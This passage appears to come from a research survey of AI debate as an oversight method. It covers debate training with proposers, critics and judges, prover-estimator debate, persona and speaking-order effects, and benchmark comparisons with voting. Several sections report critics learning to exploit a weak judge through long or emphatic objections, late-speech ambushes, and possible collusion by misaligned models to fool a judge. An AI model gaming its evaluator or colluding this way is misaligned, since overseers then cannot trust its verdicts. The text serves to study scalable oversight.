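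In another test, the prompt told the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and peak accuracy was similar to that of an ordinary proposer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a mild test, because a model can drop an instruction more easily than an aim it acquired in training. They also concede that two already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge, and they plan to start debate training before a model would do that.

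### Critics that exploit the judge

The default prompt in these experiments described the critic as an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely accepted a solution, because each acceptance reduced its reward. Another prompt, which asked for the strongest evidence against the solution, produced the same behavior.

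Some of the critic's objections were useful, such as pointing out steps that the proposer had skipped. Others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critiques kept getting longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge favored long replies, and the critic had an advantage because it could tailor its objections to a finished solution, while the proposer had to anticipate every possible objection.

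A critic that always wins also removes the training signal, because right solutions then earn no more reward than wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalized critiques longer than a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, which kept the contest balanced. They think that without a restriction like this, training with debate will usually lead to judge exploitation. But some real errors take more than 150 words to explain, and a short critique may not convince the judge.

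A concurrent experiment also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge, but it used a smaller open model and had a different outcome. The solutions improved, but the judge's verdicts got worse. The critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emphatic language without identifying real errors, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In longer debates, the critic sometimes approved the solution at first and attacked it only in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

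Solutions can still improve under a judge that rejects correct work, as long as it accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. Such rejections are therefore less damaging than the exploitation in Kenton and colleagues' judge-only runs, where wrong solutions came to earn as much reward as right ones. They are still a bad sign for a supervisor who hopes to rely on the debate itself.

The results conflict less than they first appear to. Both experiments found that training with a critic improved solutions, and both found that an unrestricted critic exploits the judge. Several differences could explain why only Kenton and colleagues kept the judge's verdicts stable:

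| | Kenton and colleagues | Concurrent experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | The model had much to learn about solving and criticizing | The starting model and judge could already handle most of the problems |
| Private reasoning | Long hidden reasoning before each reply | A limit of 768 tokens, which made the model weaker |
| Length of critiques | At most 50 to 150 words | No comparably strict limit |

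Kenton and colleagues emphasize the difficulty of the problems. If nearly all solutions are right, a critic rewarded only for rejections will seldom find a real flaw, so it has more to gain from attacking correct work. A short limit on reasoning makes this worse, because a critic that cannot work through a problem can do little except use rhetoric. Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time, and the concurrent result is early and comes from few runs.

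The judge may be part of the problem. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* found that an untrained judge gave a score of 0.9 or more to 29% of model-written critiques that an expert considered extremely weak. It overrated only 10% of equally weak critiques written by people, perhaps because models write more fluently and confidently. After training, the judge gave none of these critiques such a high score. A better judge might allow longer critiques, although Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong enough training will find flaws in any fixed judge.

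Even an honest critic may struggle to persuade a judge. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic on solutions from a fixed proposer. The critic learned to classify the solutions reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear training signal, or it may have revised its initial judgments too rarely.

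### Does the critic itself need training?

Training both roles is expensive and unstable, so a critic that only follows a prompt would be more convenient if it worked as well. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested whether it does, without training any models. The group imitated the effect of training by choosing the most successful of many samples (best-of-N).

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The judge gave each pair a score J(a, c), its probability that solution a is correct after reading critique c. In the ideal game, the proposer picks the solution that does best against its strongest critique:

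choose a to maximize min over c of J(a, c).

Arcadia Alignment approached this ideal gradually. To simulate a best-of-n proposer, it calculated what would happen if the proposer drew n of its N solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and kept the one with the highest score. A solution that ranks r-th from the bottom is chosen with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being chosen when n = 1 and about 18% when n = 10. Reversing the ranking in the same calculation gives a critic that favors its most damaging critiques. The researchers could therefore increase the pressure on either role without generating new text. Adding 20 rebuttals to each critique brought the total to about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question, so the main test had only 28 questions.

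The questions covered programming, an earlier version of the ARC puzzles, and proofs in the formal language Lean. On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised their acceptance rate but lowered their accuracy, as in Kenton and colleagues' judge-only training. Adding a critic removed this effect. A rebuttal helped further on programming and the puzzles but made results worse on the Lean proofs, where giving the proposer more thinking tokens worked better than debate.

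Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference to accuracy in any of the three domains. According to a follow-up comment on the study, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques gave a large improvement, probably because it evened out noise in the scores, while picking the strongest critique added little except on programming problems with a rebuttal. If so, much of the critic's benefit comes from repeated assessment rather than opposition.

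One of the study's examples also shows that a critique can persuade the judge despite containing an error. A proposer had guessed a formula for the average number of steps that a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped graph. A weak critique left the judge's probability that the solution was correct at 59%. A stronger one lowered it to zero by testing the formula on a center with two neighbors. The formula gives 6 steps for this case, and the critic said the true answer was 4. Arcadia Alignment describes this as a successful counterexample. The true answer is actually 5: one step to the first neighbor, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the other. The critic was right that the formula was wrong, but the judge missed the critic's arithmetic error.

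Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about untrained critics. In their preliminary runs, training against a fixed critic did no better than training with the judge alone, and they consider training both roles together essential. Best-of-N can only select from what a model already writes about one question, whereas reinforcement learning can discover a trick that works on all questions, and a fixed critic cannot learn to expose it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit and suggests that a stronger critic may start to matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit the weaker one. Its critics also had no hidden reasoning, and its confidence intervals are too wide to rule out a small benefit.

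### Prover–estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, changes the critic's role to deal with obfuscated arguments, whose flaws even an honest critic cannot find. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives a probability that each is true, without having to pick out the false one. The prover then chooses the claim on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and the process repeats until the claim is simple enough to check. If an argument has 100 independent steps and the estimator gives each a 99% chance of being right, it can give the whole argument only a 37% chance without naming the faulty step. In theory, honesty is the best strategy at equilibrium, even if both models have similar computing power. This result requires arguments to be stable, meaning that they do not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities.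 The 100-step argument is unstable because raising each estimate to 99.9% would lift the total to 90%. Without stability, the protocol remains safe because it still discourages dishonesty, but an honest prover may be unable to establish a true claim. One way to make arguments stable relies on independent pieces of evidence, but *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* notes that the protocol cannot verify their independence.

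*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained models to play this game on questions about long stories. The prover and estimator were small Llama models, mostly with 1 billion parameters, while two larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, checked the final claims. The estimator lost points according to the squared difference between its probability and the truth, and the prover earned rewards for exposing bad estimates and reaching correct answers.

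Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward remained mostly negative. In a sample debate, the smaller claims were barely related to the original one, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better.

Guan and Hou conclude that training may fail to reach an equilibrium that rewards honesty, and they argue that scale alone does not explain the failure. The general point is sound, but their experiment is weak evidence that this protocol's incentives are at fault. They write in the abstract that agents learned to exploit the estimator, yet in the training records the prover hardly changed from its starting point. A model that cannot split a claim into relevant parts has no chance to respond to the incentives. The debates were also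 too shallow to contain obfuscated arguments, so the experiment did not test the problem the protocol was designed to solve. Guan and Hou propose training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, and only then letting a prover compete against it.

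## Personas, speaking order and the choice of model for each role

The designer of a debate can also influence how agents behave without telling them which answer to defend, by prompting them to be combative or agreeable, setting the order in which they speak, or using different models for different roles. In the experiments with the clearest controls, persona prompts changed how often agents agreed much more than how often they were right. Speaking order and the choice of model had larger effects, but the biggest reported gains depend on knowing the right answer or picking a model that has already found it.

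### Two debaters and a judge

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) wanted to stop a model from settling on its first idea. They found that a confident model rarely comes up with anything new when it reviews its own answer, even if the answer is wrong. One puzzle was to work out how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. The model answered 3, the ratio of the circumferences, and confirmed this when it checked its work. The right answer is 4, because the trip around the larger circle adds a turn.

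In one version of debate, one debater answers and the other is prompted to disagree and give its own answer. Neither has a fixed answer to defend. After each round, a judge either accepts an answer or lets the debate continue, for up to three rounds. On 200 trick arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26% when it answered directly, 27.5% after reviewing its own work, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37% with debate. Debate generated about 2.5 times as many tokens as a single step-by-step answer.

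Debate adds a second attempt, a judge and an instruction to disagree, so these scores do not show which of the three helped. The group's experiments on translating ambiguous Chinese sentences test the instruction better. They compared four versions of the prompt, ranging from one that required agreement on every point to one that forbade any agreement. Good translations needed some disagreement, but forbidding agreement worked less well than the default prompt, which told debaters that they need not fully agree. Every version mentioned agreement, so the poor result from requiring it may show only that ordering agents to agree does harm.

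The choice of model also affected the judge's decisions. Judging debates between itself and GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 chose its own translation in 136 of 200 cases when it spoke second and in 120 when it spoke first. Liang and colleagues conclude that a judge may favor its own model. But GPT-4 was also the better translator, so the judge may have been choosing the better translation. Having GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same debates would help separate the two explanations.

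### From troublemaker to peacemaker

Yao and colleagues, who introduced the disagreement collapse rate, varied agreeableness more finely, using prompts for eight levels. These ranged from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony ahead of accuracy. They tested every pairing of these levels, along with agents that had no persona. The table shows the accuracy of two-agent debates on CommonsenseQA.

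| Models | Pairings | Worst pairing | No personas | Best pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Qwen3-32B | 45 | 81.98% | 83.62% | 83.87% |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B | 81 | 78.95% | 81.00% | 82.06% |

The best Qwen pairing got 3 more of the 1,221 questions right than agents without personas, and the best mixed pairing got 13 more. Each result is the highest of dozens of scores on the same questions, so gains this small could be due to luck. Choosing a pairing on half the questions and testing it on the other half would show whether the benefit is real. A single Qwen agent scored 85.5%, higher than any pairing in the table.

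Personas made more difference on MMLU-Pro, where the best and worst pairings of Qwen and Llama were 5.9 points apart. The worst teams usually consisted of very agreeable agents. Many of the best teams combined peacemakers with troublemakers, and Yao and colleagues recommend this mix, but Qwen and Llama did best on CommonsenseQA when both were troublemakers. The evidence is stronger for avoiding teams in which every agent is agreeable.

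Giving the judge a persona had little effect. In two of the team set-ups on CommonsenseQA, accuracy stayed around 86% to 87% at all eight levels. The judge had to pick one of the debaters' answers, so its persona could matter only when those answers differed.

### Telling agents how they relate to one another

Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, described the agents' relationships rather than their personalities. Each agent's prompt stated how favorably the agents regarded one another, how much they trusted one another's statements, or how they responded to one another's opinions (which the researchers call influence). The statements could be positive or negative, and every agent saw all of them. Three different models then answered each question and revised their answers twice.

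Influence had the clearest effect in a team of open models (Llama 3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B and Mixtral-8x22B) answering 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. The table covers the questions on which the agents initially disagreed, and its shares are calculated from the paper's rates.

| Final result | All relations negative | All relations positive |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 22.6% | 44.9% |
| Unanimous and wrong | 11.2% | 32.0% |
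| Not unanimous | 66.2% | 23.1% |

Compared with negative relations between agents, positive relations doubled the share of disputes that ended in a unanimous correct answer, but nearly tripled the share that ended in a unanimous wrong one. Unanimity was therefore a weaker sign of correctness, with 58.4% of unanimous answers right under positive relations and 66.9% under negative ones.

Most of the extra agreement must have come from dissenters joining an existing majority or from groups resolving three-way splits. It did not come from better arguments overturning wrong majorities. When two of the three agents started with the same wrong answer, the group reached correct agreement in 4.4% of cases with negative relations and 4.8% with positive ones. Groups also rarely went from a correct majority to a unanimous error.

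Shen and colleagues also included a control that many persona experiments lack, a team whose prompts did not mention relations. This control matters because a persona that beats its opposite may still be worse than no persona. Across both teams they tested, accuracy was lower with positive relations than with no mention of relations in 10 of 12 comparisons, and lower with neutral relations in all 12. Without the control, the open models' results would have suggested that friendly agents debate better, since their accuracy was higher with positive relations than with negative ones in all six comparisons.

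Agents may also hide disagreement that they already have. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model this with three rates. Agents withhold dissent at rate c, come to believe an answer they have stated at rate a, and correct themselves at a net rate γ. In their model, discussion can overturn a wrong initial majority only if

c < γ / (γ + a).

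For example, if γ is 0.1 and a is 0.3, agents must withhold dissent less than 25% of the time. Telling agents not to withhold dissent increased the gain from discussion. This instruction differs from assigning an agent to disagree, because agents are told only to voice disagreement they already have.

### Sincere and assigned dissent in human groups

An agent instructed to disagree resembles a devil's advocate, a group member asked to argue against the prevailing view. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her students tested whether a devil's advocate is as useful as a sincere dissenter. As Nemeth recounts in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), participants in groups of four used computers to discuss compensation for an injury. Everyone initially favored a low amount. The researchers had programmed the comments that each participant saw from the others, and in some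 groups one member argued for a high amount.

The arguments were identical, but some participants believed the dissenter was sincere, while others knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. People who faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate came up with more reasons to support the view they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then varied what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. The group either did not know this opinion, knew that it opposed the assigned position, or knew that it matched. The sincere dissenter again used the same script as the advocates, and the researchers counted and rated the solutions that participants proposed for a management problem. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any kind of devil's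 advocate, even one who the group knew agreed with the assigned position.

Weaker arguments cannot explain the difference, because the words never changed. Nemeth suggests that people treat role-players differently because they cannot hope to persuade someone who is playing a part. When the arguments are not scripted, they may also be weaker. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, cite research showing that devil's advocates struggle to argue for points they do not believe. Carro and colleagues found that models are more persuasive when they argue for their own beliefs, so AI debaters may have a similar problem.

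It is less clear whether language models also discount an objection because it was assigned. Researchers could adapt Nemeth's design by giving an agent the same objection twice, once as a peer's own view and once as a view the peer was assigned to defend. The human experiments also measured thinking and the quality of ideas, not whether a group reached a correct answer, so they do not show which kind of dissent makes a debate more accurate.

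Assigned dissent may still help when a group already disagrees. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) studied groups of three that divided money between two alternatives over several decisions. Members either shared a preference at the start or differed, and some groups appointed a devil's advocate. Groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less inclined to keep investing in a losing choice.

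Han and Martelaro's experiment shows how to separate the effect of an opponent from the effect of its questions. They asked 45 design students to redesign a city website and then revise their proposals. One group reflected without help, another read written prompts about conflicts between the people affected, and a third received objections from an AI agent that followed the same framework. The students with written prompts and those with the agent reported reconsidering more and made more improvements than those who only reflected. The agent introduced more conflicting perspectives, but students got much of the benefit from the written prompts alone.

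### Speaking last and speaking first

*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studied consensus-seeking debates. Agents gave more weight to solutions that appeared later in the prompt, so the researchers tested an arrangement called Truth Last, which puts the correct solutions at the end. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 22%, and the largest gain in the main results is 24.4 percentage points.

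Truth Last requires knowing the answer in advance, so it serves as an upper bound rather than a usable method. Its results are also weak evidence of the agents' ability to recognize a good argument, because it puts the correct answer where they are most likely to follow it. In a separate test, agents favored the answer in the later solutions whether it was right or wrong. Placing 20 solutions for one answer after 40 for another was enough to change the results by 50%.

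To do without an answer key, Qian Zhang and colleagues give each agent a consistency score based on how likely other agents are to give the same answer:

consistency of agent i = Σ P(agent i's answer = agent k's answer), summed over every other agent k.

The solution with the highest score goes last. If three of five agents answer 595 and two answer 225, each agent that chose 595 agrees with two others and each that chose 225 agrees with one, so the solutions for 595 go at the end. The score uses agreement as a proxy for correctness, so it reinforces the majority's answer even when that answer is wrong.

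The table compares accuracy on two kinds of reasoning problem, with ten agents and one round of debate.

| Model and task | Self-consistency | Ordinary debate | Most consistent last | Truth Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, logical deduction | 54.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, geometric shapes | 28.8% | 25.2% | 28.4% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, logical deduction | 60.2% | 70.4% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
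| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, geometric shapes | 74.0% | 65.2% | 74.8% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, logical deduction | 82.4% | 87.2% | 89.2% | 90.4% |

Ordering by consistency achieved only part of the gain from Truth Last. With Qwen2.5-3B, this ordering recovered most of the accuracy lost in debate but did not beat self-consistency, much like Choi and colleagues' methods that favor the majority answer. Where it clearly beat self-consistency, as with Qwen2.5-7B on logical deduction, ordinary debate had already provided most of the improvement. These debates use 20 responses per question, so a matched control would be a vote over 20 independent answers.

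When agents take turns, the first speaker has the advantage. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested teams of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one, across ten model combinations and four question sets. When the stronger agent spoke last, it had less influence and the team was less accurate.

The two results are compatible because "order" means something different in each. Qian Zhang's agents all commit to an answer before seeing anyone else's, and only the arrangement of the text changes. In Xu's debates, only the first speaker answers independently, and the others read that answer before giving their own, so a weak first answer can influence the rest of the debate.

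Xu and colleagues then used personality prompts to help the stronger agent when it spoke last. Prompts about extraversion mainly changed how much the agents wrote. Making the stronger agent less agreeable restored some of its influence and raised the team's accuracy. But influence moved toward whichever side was less agreeable, even if it was the weaker one, so the prompt improves accuracy only if the designer knows which model should have more influence. A designer who knows this should also check whether that model does better alone.

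Presentation can affect human judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about a detective story and choose between two suspects. In each of the four stories, the same side always spoke first, so the study cannot separate the effect of speaking order from that of the story.

The experiment instead tested style, by rewriting one side's arguments to include jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early idea meant to anchor the judge's thinking. These changes moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The effect is probably larger than that of typical rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had shifted the verdict of at least one AI judge. Still, a prompt about style can affect who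 wins without changing a side's position or evidence.

### Choosing a model for each role

A model that is good at answering questions may not be good at debating them. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that Pixtral alone scored 70% on questions about real-world images, compared with 64% for Claude 3.5. When copies of one model filled every role in Liang and colleagues' debate format, Pixtral's score fell to 62%, while Claude's was about 63%.

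Their method therefore chooses a model for each role separately on every question. Each candidate writes a sample contribution for every role, and all the candidates, including the one that wrote it, rate each sample from 1 to 5 on several criteria. The model with the highest average rating gets the role, and one model can fill more than one role. In one example, a candidate for objector simply agreed with the opening answer and received a 2, while another found a mistake in that answer and received a 5.

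The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. In the second format, the agents' roles are different methods of reasoning, such as working step by step or writing a program.

| How models were assigned | Liang and colleagues' format | Different reasoning methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral in every role | 44.6% | 50.5% |
| Nova Premier in every role | 52.5% | 54.5% |
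| Claude 3.5 in every role | 54.2% | 58.9% |
| Best of three random assignments | 55.6% | 60.3% |
| Chosen for each question | 59.2% | 66.3% |

The gain over the best single-model team was 5 to 7 points. The abstract reports a much larger improvement, up to 74.8%, relative to the score of one particular single-model team.

Miao Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that selection adds computation but do not measure how much. With three models and three roles, it takes nine calls for each model to write a sample for each role. If each model rates all the candidates for one role in a single call, as in the paper's example prompt, the ratings take another nine. Selection then takes 18 calls before the debate begins, while a full three-round debate in Liang and colleagues' format takes about nine.

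The ratings may also measure whether a model answered correctly rather than how well it would debate. One criterion for the opening debater is whether its sample "arrives at the right answer" through valid reasoning. A model that has just solved the question will therefore tend to get the role, and the debate may add little to an answer the system has already found.

Two controls would help show where the gain comes from. The first would skip the debate and take the answer from the highest-rated sample or from a vote over all the samples. If this scored about as well, the extra attempts and the ratings would explain the improvement. The second would keep the models that the ratings selected but shuffle their roles. If accuracy fell, that would be evidence that matching models to roles matters. The random assignments in the table cannot test this, because they also change which models take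 part, and they involve no extra attempts at the question.

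## Results in mathematics, code, general text and safety tests

In mathematics, majority voting usually matches or beats debate when both use the same number of responses. Debate has a small advantage on some knowledge questions. In safety tests, some debate designs produce almost no harmful replies, while others produce more than a single model does. The reported gains on programming tasks come from comparisons that did not match compute, and running the code often settles what the agents would otherwise argue about. Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 or 2025.

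### Three kinds of debate on three tests

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared the three kinds of debate outside error detection. It is the retitled version of their paper on collaborative debate. The debaters were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tests were GSM8K (school mathematics), the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and a set of harmful requests, but no code. The paper compared the methods at equal budgets of model calls, and the table shows the results for the largest budget.

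| Method | GSM8K: correct | AIME 2024: correct | Harmful requests: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 90.8% | 13.3% | 31.7% |
| Llama alone | 89.4% | 6.7% | 15.3% |
| Collaborative debate | 90.6% | 20.0% | 0.3% |
| Consensus-seeking debate | 87.8% | 6.7% | 23.2% |
| Competitive debate | 56.4% | 3.3% | 30.3% |

On GSM8K, collaborative debate tied with Qwen. Most of these questions were probably never debated, because Chen and colleagues' protocol skips the debate when the first answers agree. On AIME, debate beat Qwen at only one budget, solving six of the 30 problems to Qwen's four. With smaller budgets of four or eight calls, debate solved three and Qwen still solved four.

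Competitive debate scored 88% on GSM8K with four calls but 47% with eight. One possible reason is that the format requires a dispute even when both models have the right answer. A judge that cannot tell the assigned wrong answer from the right one would then score about 50%.

The largest difference is on harmful requests. Attack success, the share of requests that get a harmful reply, was 0% to 0.3% for collaborative debate at every budget and 20% to 23% for consensus-seeking debate. However, a system that refused every request would also score 0%. Testing on a matching set of harmless requests would show whether collaborative debate helps the models recognize harm or only makes them more cautious.

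Chen and colleagues also compared voting with collaborative debate at equal compute on RealMistake, their error-detection test. Voting leveled off at an average F2 of about 82 by 28 calls, and collaborative debate scored higher. Flagging every response would have scored higher than both.

Debate did worse in a broader comparison. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), first circulated as *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models. The methods won fewer than 20% of their comparisons with chain-of-thought prompting, in which one model reasons step by step and answers once. The paper argues that earlier work made debate look better by comparing it with weak baselines on only a few benchmarks.

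### Mathematics: voting is hard to beat

Choi and colleagues compared a single agent, a vote over five agents' first answers, and nine versions of debate among five agents. The debates lasted two, three or five rounds. In some versions, every agent read every other agent's answer; in others, each agent read only a few; and in the rest, a central agent combined the responses. The table shows the percentage correct on each of their seven tests. The debate figure is from the best of the nine versions on each test, which favors debate.

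| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: one agent | Vote | Best debate | Llama-3.1-8B: one agent | Vote | Best debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 84.0 | 73.2 | 89.0 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 94.0 | 90.3 | 73.9 | 87.3 | 81.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 81.6 | 74.4 | 82.0 | 80.1 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 37.9 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 62.7 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
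| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 67.7 | 78.0 | 75.7 |
| Human preferences | 47.7 | 48.7 | 50.7 | 44.4 | 49.7 | 54.0 |

On the two mathematics tests, the vote beat the best debate by 4 to 15 points. The vote takes five responses, while an ordinary two-round debate among five agents takes 15, including the first answers. Debates with a central agent did worst. With Qwen, they scored at most 55% on arithmetic, compared with 81% for a single agent.

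With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the gap on GSM8K nearly disappeared, with the vote at 94.3% and the best debate at 94.0%. A single 32B agent scored only 76%, which is odd because the 7B model scored 87% alone. Something other than mathematical ability, such as answers in an unreadable format, may have lowered the 32B agent's score, so the gains from voting and debate may be overstated.

Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, matched the methods more closely by giving each one up to 16 responses per problem. They also varied how debate divided those responses between agents and rounds. The table shows the percentage correct on MATH500, a set of 500 problems of mixed difficulty.

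| Model | Vote over 16 answers | 8 agents, 2 rounds | 4 agents, 4 rounds | 2 agents, 8 rounds | One agent revising its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 59.1 | 52.9 | 51.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1 | 72.0 | 71.3 | 69.2 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 76.0 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.1 | 82.3 | 80.8 | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4 | 78.8 | 77.4 | 77.2 | 73.4 |
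| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 79.2 | 79.0 | 77.2 | 75.1 |

Accuracy falls from left to right in every row except for one small reversal with GPT-4o-mini, so results were generally better when more of the budget went into independent answers and less into revision. The budgets were not matched exactly. Debates sometimes used fewer than 16 responses because they ended early when all the agents agreed, but the agents also had to read one another's work, which added computation.

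A single agent revising its own answer did worst here. Self-correction did better for Bertalanič and Fortuna, but in their experiments ten agents revised their answers separately and then voted, which kept the benefit of independent answers.

### Whether harder problems favor debate

Yang and colleagues conclude that debate becomes more useful as problems get harder and models get weaker. Their evidence is results on 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best debate set-up scored 4.4% and the vote scored 2.2%. With the 3B model, the scores were 11.1% and 8.9%. Each gain is little more than one problem. Yang and colleagues say that debate doubled the 3B model's accuracy, but in their figures only the 1.5B model's accuracy doubled. With GPT-4o, the vote was ahead by two problems.

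There is still a good reason to expect the pattern. *When Debate Helps* divides debate's effect into what it recovers and what it damages. For a group's first answers, let V be the share of questions on which the majority vote is right, H the share on which the vote is wrong but at least one agent is right, and N the share on which no agent is right. Then

gain over the vote = H × (share of H that debate corrects) + N × (share of N that debate corrects) − V × (share of V that debate spoils).

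Suppose the vote is right on 94% of easy questions and at least one agent is right on another 4%. If debate corrects half of that 4%, it gains 2 points, but overturning just over 2% of the correct votes would cancel the gain. Suppose that on hard questions the vote is right 20% of the time and at least one agent is right on another 30%. If debate corrects a tenth of that 30%, it gains 3 points, and it can overturn almost 15% of the correct votes and still improve accuracy.

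Yang and colleagues found that when only one of four agents started with the right answer, the debate still reached it 64% of the time. A lone correct agent may prevail more easily in mathematics than on multiple-choice questions, because three mistaken agents often give three different numbers, so no majority opposes the correct one.

The formula compares debate only with a vote on the group's own first answers. A matched test needs a vote over more answers, and *When Debate Helps* compared debates among four agents with a vote over 20 answers. With Qwen3-4B, debate scored 92.7% and the vote 91.2% on AMC12, a high-school competition, but the vote was slightly ahead on MATH500. With OLMo-3-7B, the vote was ahead on both, by three points on MATH500. The paper also tested four OLMo groups on MATH500. On 3% to 6% of problems, the first vote missed a correct answer that an agent had given, but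 debate still lowered each group's overall accuracy.

Current models have little room to improve on these tests. *VeRA* (2026), a method for generating new problems from old ones, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered about 97% of GSM8K correctly. Both models missed 28 of the 1,319 questions, and some of those 28 are probably flawed. On 14 problems from the 2024 AIME, the best models averaged 94%. Even the small Qwen3-4B scored 92% on MATH500 with voting.

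The high AIME scores may be partly due to models having seen the problems in training. When *VeRA* changed the numbers in the problems, the average accuracy of 16 models fell by 14 points on the 2024 exam and by 7 points on the 2025 exam, although it altered both exams about equally. The models may have seen more of the older exam. Debates about problems that the agents partly remember are weak evidence of how they would handle new ones.

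### Checking answers to competition problems

Debate has helped much more with checking difficult answers than with solving problems. *When Wrong Answers Look Right*, by Sun, Xu and colleagues, describes AEGIS-D, a system that decides whether a proposed answer to an olympiad-level problem is correct. *VeRA* gives a more detailed report of a test with the same figures. The test used 195 proposed answers to 58 problems, and 58 of the answers were right and 137 were wrong.

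Five copies of GPT-5.2 check each answer. One looks for errors in algebra, one checks whether the theorems apply, one solves the problem independently, one tests extreme cases, and one checks the numbers. They exchange objections for up to five rounds, and each must make a new concrete check in every round. An agent can report that the evidence supports or refutes the answer, or that the reasoning is insufficient. The system accepts an answer only if at least three agents report support, so it does not accept an answer just because the agents found no error.

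| Average over three runs | One GPT-5.2 judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 58) | 30.3 | 37.0 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 137) | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Share of accepted answers that were right | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Problems with every answer classified correctly (of 58) | 19.3 | 34.7 |

The system accepted seven more right answers, whereas a stricter threshold alone would have made it reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Its judgments were therefore better overall. It still rejected more than a third of the right answers, sometimes because an agent raised a mistaken mathematical objection.

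The comparison gives the judge one call and the debate up to 25, so Sun and colleagues varied the parts of the system. After accounting for repeated checking, they attribute most of the remaining reduction in false acceptances to the acceptance rule and the different roles. Neither requires a debate, because five agents could check an answer from different angles and apply the same rule without reading one another's objections. A comparison with 25 such independent checks would show what exchanging objections contributes.

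### Code: debate about where to look

Unlike most text, code can be run. In software repair, a test can therefore reject a patch regardless of what the agents think of it, provided that suitable tests exist.

*SWE-Debate* (2025) uses debate mainly before that stage, to decide where a fault is and how to fix it. The system first maps how a program's functions and classes depend on one another. It traces several paths along which the fault might have spread, and agents rank them and vote for one. Five agents then propose repair plans, criticize one another's plans and revise their own. Another agent combines the revised plans, and a search procedure edits the code.

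*SWE-Debate* was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues in which the repaired program must pass the benchmark's tests. With DeepSeek-V3, it resolved 41.4% of the issues, compared with 38.8% for the best other systems using the same model. Chance could explain this difference of 13 issues.

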